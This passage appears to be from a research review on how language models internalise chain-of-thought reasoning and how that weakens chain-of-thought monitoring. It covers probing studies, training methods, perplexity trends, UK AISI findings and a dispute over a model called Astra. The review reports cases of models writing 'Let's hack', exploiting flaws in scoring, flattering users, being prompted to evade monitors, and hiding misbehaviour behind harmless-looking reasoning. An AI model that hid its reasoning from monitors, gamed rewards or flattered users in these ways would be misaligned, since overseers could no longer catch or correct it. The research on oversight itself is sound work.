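On nine-digit numbers, the internalised model was 11 times as fast as the one that wrote out its working. An earlier method, which trained a student's internal activations to match those of a teacher that wrote out its steps, was only 10% accurate on five-digit numbers. On 11-digit numbers, stepwise internalisation could not remove all the working. A model that kept part of it was more than 70% accurate and four times as fast as one that wrote it all out.

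The method worked less well on GSM8K, the set of primary-school maths problems:

| Model | Full working | Trained on answers only | Stepwise internalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 41% | 13% | 30% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 44% | 17% | 35% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 74% | 28% | 31% |
| Mistral 7B | 68% | 38% | 51% |

Internalisation recovered about two thirds of the benefit of written working for GPT-2 Medium, 43% for Mistral and only 7% for Phi-3. These results are still better than that of the System 2 distillation experiment, which removed all the working at once and gained nothing on GSM8K. But gradual removal may not be the main reason for the difference, because Deng and colleagues had about 378,000 training problems, compared with 7,461 in that experiment, and the working they removed was only about 20 tokens long.

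### Whether the model still performs the steps

An internalised model may be carrying out the deleted steps silently, or it may have found a shortcut. Yu (2024), in *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, looked for the steps inside the Mistral model that Deng and colleagues had trained on GSM8K. The test problems were chains such as E = 8, D = E − 5, C = D + 2, with a question about the last value. For every layer, Yu trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict each intermediate value from the activations at the final token of the prompt.

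In the trained model, the values appeared in order, each in a later layer than the one before. On five-step problems, the model ran out of layers before it reached the fourth and fifth values. Yu also tested Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model with no such training, by telling it to answer directly. Here the probes found the first value and the final answer but very little in between. Reversing the order of the equations made both models less accurate:

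| Steps | Trained Mistral, usual order | Trained Mistral, reversed | Prompted Qwen, usual order | Prompted Qwen, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78.2% | 13.7% | 99.8% | 89.0% |
| 4 | 31.9% | 4.7% | 83.2% | 41.9% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 1.8% | 65.2% | 14.9% |

Dividing every number by ten lowered Mistral's accuracy on three-step problems to 10.0%. With written reasoning, Qwen models as small as 1.5 billion parameters got nearly every version right. Mistral had therefore internalised a procedure that depended heavily on how the problem was written.

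Yu suggests that Qwen guesses from experience instead of working through the steps. The evidence for this is weaker because the probes covered only the last token. Qwen could have calculated D while reading the line that defines it and stored the result at that line. Reversing the equations prevents this, because each line then comes before the values it depends on, and a token can't draw on later text. Qwen's large drop on reversed problems fits the idea that it calculates values as it reads.

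### How a two-layer model multiplies

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), Bai, Pres and colleagues found this kind of storage in a much smaller model. They trained a two-layer transformer from scratch with stepwise internalisation, and it multiplied four-digit numbers with 100% accuracy. The same network trained only on answers got fewer than 1% right.

If the digits of the two numbers are aᵢ and bⱼ, counting from the right and starting at zero, digit k of the answer is

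c_k = (s_k + r_(k−1)) mod 10, where s_k = Σ aᵢbⱼ over all pairs with i + j = k

and r_(k−1) is the number carried from the previous digit. For 12 × 34, s₀ is 2 × 4 = 8. Next, s₁ is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, which gives a digit of 0 and a carry of 1. Finally, s₂ is 1 × 3 = 3, and adding the carry gives 4. The answer is 408.

In the internalised model, attention heads in the first layer pick out pairs of digits and store information about their products at earlier tokens. Before the model writes a digit of the answer, the second layer collects the products that digit depends on. The products don't depend on one another, so the model can compute them in parallel.

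The two-layer model trained only on answers learned the first two digits and the last, then the third, but never the four in between. A 12-layer version got stuck in the same way. Bai and colleagues then added a second training target, the running sum s_k + r_(k−1), which a simple readout had to predict from the model's activations. With this target, the two-layer model reached 99% accuracy without seeing any written working, which shows that the original model had enough layers but had failed to learn the computation.

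Bai and colleagues' further claim that making the model bigger does not help is too strong. Deng and colleagues' GPT-2 Small, trained on answers only and with ten times as many examples, solved 29% of four-digit problems. MathGLM, a 2-billion-parameter model trained for arithmetic, solved 95%.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) instead attributes the difficulty to writing the numbers in a single line. On a two-dimensional grid of digit products, each step involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. But that network applies its local step repeatedly, so the result doesn't show that a single pass would be enough.

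### Learning the steps and failing on unfamiliar inputs

Mathematical results now support the idea that written steps can guide training and then be removed. The usual test case is parity, in which the model must say whether a hidden subset of the bits in a string contains an odd or even number of ones. Under standard assumptions about precision and sample size, gradient-based training can't learn parity efficiently from answers alone.

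Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, proved that a simplified transformer can learn to compute parity without writing out the steps if training removes them in stages. With eight relevant bits, the steps compute the parity of four pairs, then of two groups of four, then of all eight. Each training stage blanks out another level of these results, and another layer of the model takes over the calculation. For k relevant bits, the method needs log₂ k layers and the same number of training stages. The blanked positions remain in the input as scratch space, but the model fills them all in a single pass.

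*Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a one-layer model and tests transformers on more varied tasks. The transformers had to track either a running total modulo n or a series of rearrangements of three items, over 15 to 25 steps. Models trained only on the final state failed, while those that wrote every state succeeded. Models trained by stepwise internalisation often succeeded too, in some cases with a single layer.

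When the researchers changed how they chose the inputs, for example by making the totals unusually high or low, far fewer of the internalised models stayed above 95% accuracy, while the models that wrote their steps hardly got worse. In two runs that the researchers followed closely, performance on the unusual inputs declined as more of the written steps disappeared. A test with inputs chosen the same way as the training data would miss this loss.

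With the same number of parameters, wider networks internalised the steps more often than deeper ones. Networks with 25 layers did poorly, even though they had enough layers to give each of 25 steps its own. This differs from the layer-by-layer pattern that Yu found in Mistral and suggests that training often finds a parallel method instead of moving each written step into a layer. Totals modulo a prime such as 11 were also harder to internalise than totals modulo 12. Tsilivis and colleagues think this is because a network can track remainders modulo 3 and 4 separately and combine them to get the remainder modulo 12, but has no such shortcut for 11.

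They also found that deleting the working gradually may be unnecessary. After training on a mixture of examples with full, partial and no working, each marked with the length of working required, the same model could either answer directly or write out every step.

### AlphaGo Zero with and without search

Tsilivis and colleagues mention AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, as an earlier example of internalisation. Its neural network takes a position and, in one pass, suggests moves and estimates who will win. A search procedure then uses the network to explore many continuations before choosing a move. During training, the network learned to predict the moves that the search selected and the winner of the game. As the network improved, so did the search, which gave the network better moves to learn from.

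Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, reported Elo ratings for their final program of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The network started from random play and, without search, became nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015, which was rated 3,144 with search. But it was still 2,130 points weaker than the same network with search. Taken literally, the Elo formula implies that it would win about one in 200,000 games against the full program.

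Reflection in a language model differs from this search in several ways. The rules of Go determine which position follows each move and who has won, so the network can't get these facts wrong, whereas a language model's critique of its own draft may be mistaken. A better Go network also makes the search stronger, so the search can stay ahead of the network, but a good enough translation leaves a critic with little to correct. The Go network chooses each move in a single pass, while a language model makes a pass for every token of a translation. Small weaknesses also add up over a game of a couple of hundred moves, so a gap in Elo ratings can't be converted into the accuracy a language model would lose by answering directly.

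## General-purpose models that answer with little or no visible reasoning

Like AlphaGo Zero's network, general-purpose language models have become better at answering directly, although their developers have mostly trained them to reason in writing. OpenAI attributes the improvement to better base models and some changes in architecture. A base model is a network that has been pretrained to predict text but has not yet had any reinforcement learning.

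### Scores with reasoning on and off

Many current models let users choose how much they reason. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, counts roughly five or six effort settings for each of the three sizes of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July 2026. Low settings reduce quality much more on some tasks than on others.

Skipping visible reasoning usually lowers translation quality only slightly. The three large models in the Hy-MT3 tests gained less than four GEMBA points from thinking. Jungo and An's larger model, when trained without thinking, gained less than one COMET point from thinking and wrote almost 20 times as many tokens.

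On the AIME 2025 maths competition, ESTAR's accuracy was 43 percentage points higher than that of a version that skipped its reasoning, though it used two and a half times as many tokens. The version without reasoning could still include plenty of working in its answers, so answering without any working would probably be even less accurate.

To compare models, researchers often use a time horizon. They collect problems that people have timed, make the model answer each one immediately, and fit a curve such as

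P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as problems get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. A model that solves 80% of one-minute problems, 50% of five-minute problems and 20% of 25-minute problems has a horizon of five minutes.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, estimated this horizon for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the safety report that OpenAI published with the model, reports an estimate of about 30 minutes for maths without written reasoning. That is about three to six times the five to nine minutes that the commentator would have expected from Astra's general abilities.

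The half-hour estimate may be too high. UK AISI had little time for testing and warned that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, in which case the model could have memorized the answers. Outside researchers can't easily check, because OpenAI doesn't offer the public a setting that turns Astra's reasoning off completely. Half an hour of human work also shouldn't be equated with half an hour of consecutive steps, because people spend some of that time recalling theorems or multiplying large numbers, and a network may be able to do either within a few layers.

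### What pretraining and architecture contribute

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) investigates where this ability comes from. It studies no-CoT capability (how well a model does without a chain of thought) and CoT controllability (how well a model can follow instructions about the form or content of its reasoning). The paper uses both as rough indicators of how much a reader can learn from the reasoning. If either rises, the reasoning becomes a less dependable guide to what the model is doing.

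No-CoT capability improved as the perplexity of the base model fell. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen in training:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x_<t) )

N is the number of tokens in the text, and p(xₜ | x_<t) is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens. If it raises that probability to 1/6, its perplexity falls to 6.

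The link plausibly exists because pretraining gives models practice in answering directly. Writers often state a result without showing how they got it, and a model can predict that result well only if it has learned it or can work it out in one pass. Lower perplexity also tends to come with larger networks, which do more computation per token, so the link doesn't show whether the better models have learned more or calculate more.

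draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that the two are strongly correlated, and asks every leading developer to publish the relationship between its models' perplexity and their time horizons without reasoning, as OpenAI has done.

OpenAI has also published the perplexity of its base models over several years. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, proposes the measure as a shared basis for the industry's safety standards. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post about the figures on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training, including the training that taught models to reason.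 Perplexity began to improve again with GPT-5.3 and had improved a great deal by GPT-6.2.

If lower perplexity improves direct answers, most of the improvement at OpenAI should be recent. But OpenAI measured perplexity on a small amount of text, and the figures may not account for a change in how its models divide text into tokens, which affects the score.

The November study also found that some architectural changes raise no-CoT capability. Recurrent depth should have this effect because the model runs some of its layers more than once before it produces a token. This lengthens the chain of operations it can perform between readable tokens, which ordinary training can't do.

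### What reinforcement learning contributes

The main effect OpenAI reports for reinforcement learning is that it can increase controllability. Training on model-generated text can do the same.

This differs from the company's earlier results. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that controllability rose with model size but fell quickly with more post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. Astra's controllability rose during training and ended far above that of its predecessors. When chains of thought were between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instructions about its reasoning only 1.7% of the time. The rate was 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra. Whether post-training raises or lowers controllability probably depends on the model and on what the training rewards.

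OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) examined more directly how much readers can learn from a model's chain of thought. Over two large reinforcement learning runs, this amount increased in the early steps and then changed little. The researchers warned that two runs were not much evidence and that larger runs might have a different effect.

None of these results tests training schemes that reward direct answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning models scores the answer that follows the reasoning, so it doesn't reward answering well without reasoning. ReflectMT's second stage, by contrast, scores the draft itself. Jungo and An's experiments suggest how much this difference matters, because their models trained with thinking translated worse without it than models never trained with it. OpenAI's finding that better base models answer better directly is therefore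 not evidence for or against internalisation by reinforcement learning.

Limits on length are a partial exception. OpenAI noted in the 2025 study that limiting a model's time or tokens gives it an incentive to reason less. Methods that train a model to stop early rely on that incentive.

### What a reader can no longer see

Developers call a model monitorable if someone can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Monitoring can detect problems such as mistakes, unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies (UK AISI, *Technical primer*, 2026). Developers typically have one advanced model review another's actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

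Without visible reasoning, it is harder to find where an answer went wrong. When the SDPO-trained model in Kim and colleagues' example counted 1,000 ways to fill a grid, a reader could see from its working that it had never used the condition on the columns. If it had written only "1,000", a reader with an answer key could tell that the number was wrong but not why.

OpenAI's 2025 study includes 13 evaluations in 24 environments, and one group of them measures this kind of reading. Experts list the possible ways to solve a problem, such as the theorems that could lead to the answer, and a monitor has to tell which of them the model used. A second group changes something in the model's situation, for example by adding a hint, and tests whether the monitor can tell that this changed the answer. A third group tests whether the monitor can predict a property of the result, such as that the model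 exploited a flaw in how a program scores its work.

Without visible reasoning, readers also lose the model's expressions of doubt, which warn them that an answer may need checking. A developer can train a model to state its confidence after the answer, as Tan and colleagues did. Readers then learn how confident the model is in the whole answer, but not which step it was unsure about.

Finally, without visible reasoning, a reader may no longer notice that a model has an aim nobody wanted. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives examples of models that wrote "Let's hack" or explained that they were transferring money because a website had told them to. The transfer itself might look the same whether the user or the website had asked for it.

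Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why written reasoning can reveal misbehaviour. The first is necessity. Some tasks take more consecutive steps than a model's layers can perform, so the model has to write out some intermediate results. People can usually read these because models learn to write from human language. The second is propensity, meaning that models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. A monitor can catch misbehaviour in this case too, but harmless-looking text is then only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

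Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the argument has limits. Even when a task requires written reasoning, only some of the reasoning has to appear in the text. They think many of the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, but this is uncertain. And as models become able to do more within their layers, fewer tasks will require written reasoning.

Once a model has successfully internalised a task, it no longer needs to write out its reasoning. For example, a model that once had to write down the carries to add two numbers can add them without doing so after training. If someone then asks it to show its working, its answer may no longer depend on what it writes. A developer who plans to switch the reasoning back on for inspection may therefore find it less informative than it was before training.

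Visible reasoning matters more when an answer is hard to check by itself. A bilingual reader can find errors in a translation by comparing it with the source, and a programmer can test a function, without seeing how the model produced either. But a forecast, a medical recommendation or the result of a long calculation gives a reader very little to examine if it comes without reasoning.

### Whether written reasoning shows how the answer came about

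Removing written reasoning loses less than it seems to if that reasoning is a poor guide to what happens inside the model. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer, and there is good evidence that many are not entirely faithful. Korbak and colleagues accept that reasoning traces are incomplete and can look harmless when the model's real reasons are different. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

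However, much of the evidence on faithfulness comes from simple questions. Korbak and colleagues point out that existing tests don't separate models that need to write out their reasoning from models that merely tend to. A model that can answer an easy question in one pass may well write an explanation that has little to do with its answer. Such an explanation is weaker evidence about how faithful the model's reasoning would be in a long proof, where later steps have to use earlier ones.

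Researchers can test whether a model relies on its visible reasoning by changing part of it and seeing if the answer changes. If the answer rarely changes, the model probably didn't rely on the reasoning. Liu and Wang ran a rough version of this test by cutting reasoning traces short to see when the answer stopped changing. The answer often settled near the start of the trace for factual questions, but usually near the end for competition maths. By that measure, removing the reasoning loses much less on factual questions than on hard maths problems.

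An incomplete trace can also be useful. In OpenAI's 2025 study, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final outputs. The study scored monitors on G-mean², which multiplies the share of positive cases a monitor flags by the share of negative cases it clears, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor.

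One exception is a test of whether a model changes its judgement to please the user, where the reasoning revealed very little. A model can act on this bias without a long calculation, so the bias need not appear in its reasoning. Removing the reasoning would lose little information in this case, but only because it was already a poor guide to the model's judgement.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures the legibility and coverage of visible reasoning rather than its faithfulness. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. Another language model can rate both from the text. A direct answer has no coverage unless it includes an explanation. When coverage is high, a reader can check whether the argument is sound, though this doesn't prove that the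 model followed the reasoning it wrote.

### UK AISI's findings and the dispute over Astra

In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues expected AI systems to become harder to oversee unless developers and governments took effective action. They based this assessment on 25 expert interviews, a literature review and UK AISI's own analysis. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues followed up in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* with results from the institute's pre-release tests of advanced models. They found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

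Those tests concern agents, which carry out long tasks with tools. A monitor can read an agent's actions as well as its reasoning, so it still has something to check when there is less reasoning text. The institute also tracked the conditions that make monitoring work, rather than how often monitors miss something in ordinary use.

The release of Astra brought wider attention to the issue. According to the technology news site The Stack, OpenAI's report on the model describes a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability. Monitors that could see everything, including the reasoning and the actions, also did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. Astra uses fewer reasoning tokens, which gives a monitor less to read, but this can't fully explain the gap, because the gap remains when the outputs are about equally long.

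The decline was uneven. On some tests, monitors did almost perfectly, or about as well as they had with Sol. Monitors that saw only actions reportedly did better with Astra than before.

OpenAI does not dispute that Astra is harder to monitor. Mills (2026) reports in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that, according to OpenAI, Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, and this was unintentional. The company attributes the decline to Astra's intelligence, saying that a more intelligent model needs less written reasoning. It denies that training aimed at the reasoning text or changes in architecture caused the decline.

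OpenAI says it has found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. Most of the worrying results came from tests in which researchers told the model to evade its monitors. Overall, Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. OpenAI regards the model's own good behaviour as its main safeguard and monitoring as an extra layer. It also says that if later models show similar declines, it would soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

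Critics doubt that greater intelligence explains all of the decline. *The Information* reported that Astra used a new technique that may have made its reasoning less transparent, but OpenAI disputes the report. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, the model does use a small amount of recurrent depth, and OpenAI believes this has had minimal effect on monitoring. The commentator accepts that capability explains much of the decline but argues that the decline is too large to fit the earlier trend, and suggests that changes in training data may have contributed.

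OpenAI's perplexity figures weaken the argument from the trend. If base models barely improved from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 and then improved quickly, extrapolating from the earlier models would underestimate what Astra could do without written reasoning. But the November study also found that architecture can raise that ability, so recurrent depth may still have contributed. To separate the effect of recurrent depth from that of a better base model, OpenAI would need to compare models with the same perplexity, with and without recurrent depth.

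Pachocki also co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to release a model. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that under the European Union's code of practice for AI, developers file that kind of report with the EU's AI Office. OpenAI did publish an unfavourable result, as Korbak and colleagues recommended, but their paper didn't say how large a decline in monitorability should stop a release.

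### A reflection as a record of the answer

ReflectMT's model can still write a critique after its translation if the software lets it continue, which could restore some of what the reader loses. The critique and revision take about 290 tokens, so generating them for one translation in twenty would add an average of only about 15 tokens per sentence.

Such a critique can help a reader find errors because it is a second look at the finished translation. But because the model writes it after translating, it is much weaker evidence of how the model produced the translation. Although the later tokens have some access to the earlier computation, since a transformer's layers can read what lower layers stored at previous positions, ReflectMT's training doesn't reward the model for reporting that computation. The judge scores the critique on its analysis of the translation and has no access to how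 the model produced the translation.

In a related test in OpenAI's 2025 study, researchers asked models follow-up questions after they had answered, such as whether they had used a hint to choose the answer. This made the models easier to monitor, especially when they had first reasoned only briefly, and repeating the question helped further. However, these models could consult their original reasoning, which was still in the context, while a model that answers directly has no earlier reasoning to consult.

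The replies to these questions were also less informative to the monitors than the new reasoning the models wrote before replying. A reflection that a developer trains as part of the visible output is more like a reply than like that private reasoning. If a judge rewards the reflection for sounding thorough, the model may learn to write thorough-sounding critiques whether or not they are accurate. Constitutional AI's critiques were often inaccurate, even when the revisions that followed were improvements.

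A better record of how a model reached its answer would need a reward for accuracy. Fei and colleagues' Post-Completion Learning rewards a model for predicting its own score, and a program can check the prediction. A similar reward could train the model to report whether it used a particular hint, since researchers can check the report by comparing the model's answers with and without the hint. That would test specific claims about what caused an answer, but it wouldn't reconstruct all the steps.

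### Trained to skip reasoning, or able to do without it

A model that has learned to skip its reasoning is hard to distinguish from one that doesn't need it, because both give short answers. Running the same model on the same questions with reasoning on and off shows the difference. If the direct answers score lower, the model is leaving out something useful, but if the scores are equal, the reasoning wasn't improving accuracy. AutoThink's reward can favour skipping reasoning even when it would have raised accuracy by nearly 20 percentage points.

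The range of tasks on which direct answers improve is another clue. A better base model should give better direct answers in many areas, including those no one specifically trained it for. ReflectMT's training covers translation, so there is no reason to expect its direct answers to improve in chemistry. Some models will be in between, because a developer may start from a stronger base model and also reward brevity.

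If training removed a model's visible reasoning, more training may restore it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model for writing reasoning that is informative about its own output. The reward is based on mutual information, which Kim and colleagues also used to describe how much a solution reveals about a correct response.

The value is high when reading the reasoning makes the output much easier to predict, and zero when there is no reasoning. The method needs no labels and uses no monitor during training, so the model isn't learning to satisfy one.

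Bakker, Anwar and two co-authors tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less informative for different reasons. One had learned to compress its reasoning, which makes it the closest case to the early-stopping methods. Monitoring improved for all three. In models whose reasoning had not become less informative, the training also made unsafe responses easier to predict and made answers depend more on the reasoning. All of these models still wrote some reasoning, so the results don't show whether the method could restore reasoning in a model that answers directly.

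A model that needs less reasoning is harder to change. It can write more if asked, but the answer may not depend on the extra text. OpenAI prompted Astra to make its reasoning easier to monitor, but this didn't seem to help.

Another option is to use a weaker model that still needs to write out its reasoning. For the 2025 study, OpenAI trained a series of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100, then gave them all reinforcement learning on the same maths, science and coding tasks. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could often nearly match the accuracy of a larger model set to low effort, and it was easier to monitor. Choosing the smaller model means using more computation or accepting slightly lower accuracy, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. The size of this tax is uncertain because the researchers trained each model only once and one of the middle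 sizes didn't fit the pattern. Internalisation makes the opposite trade, giving up readable steps to save tokens.
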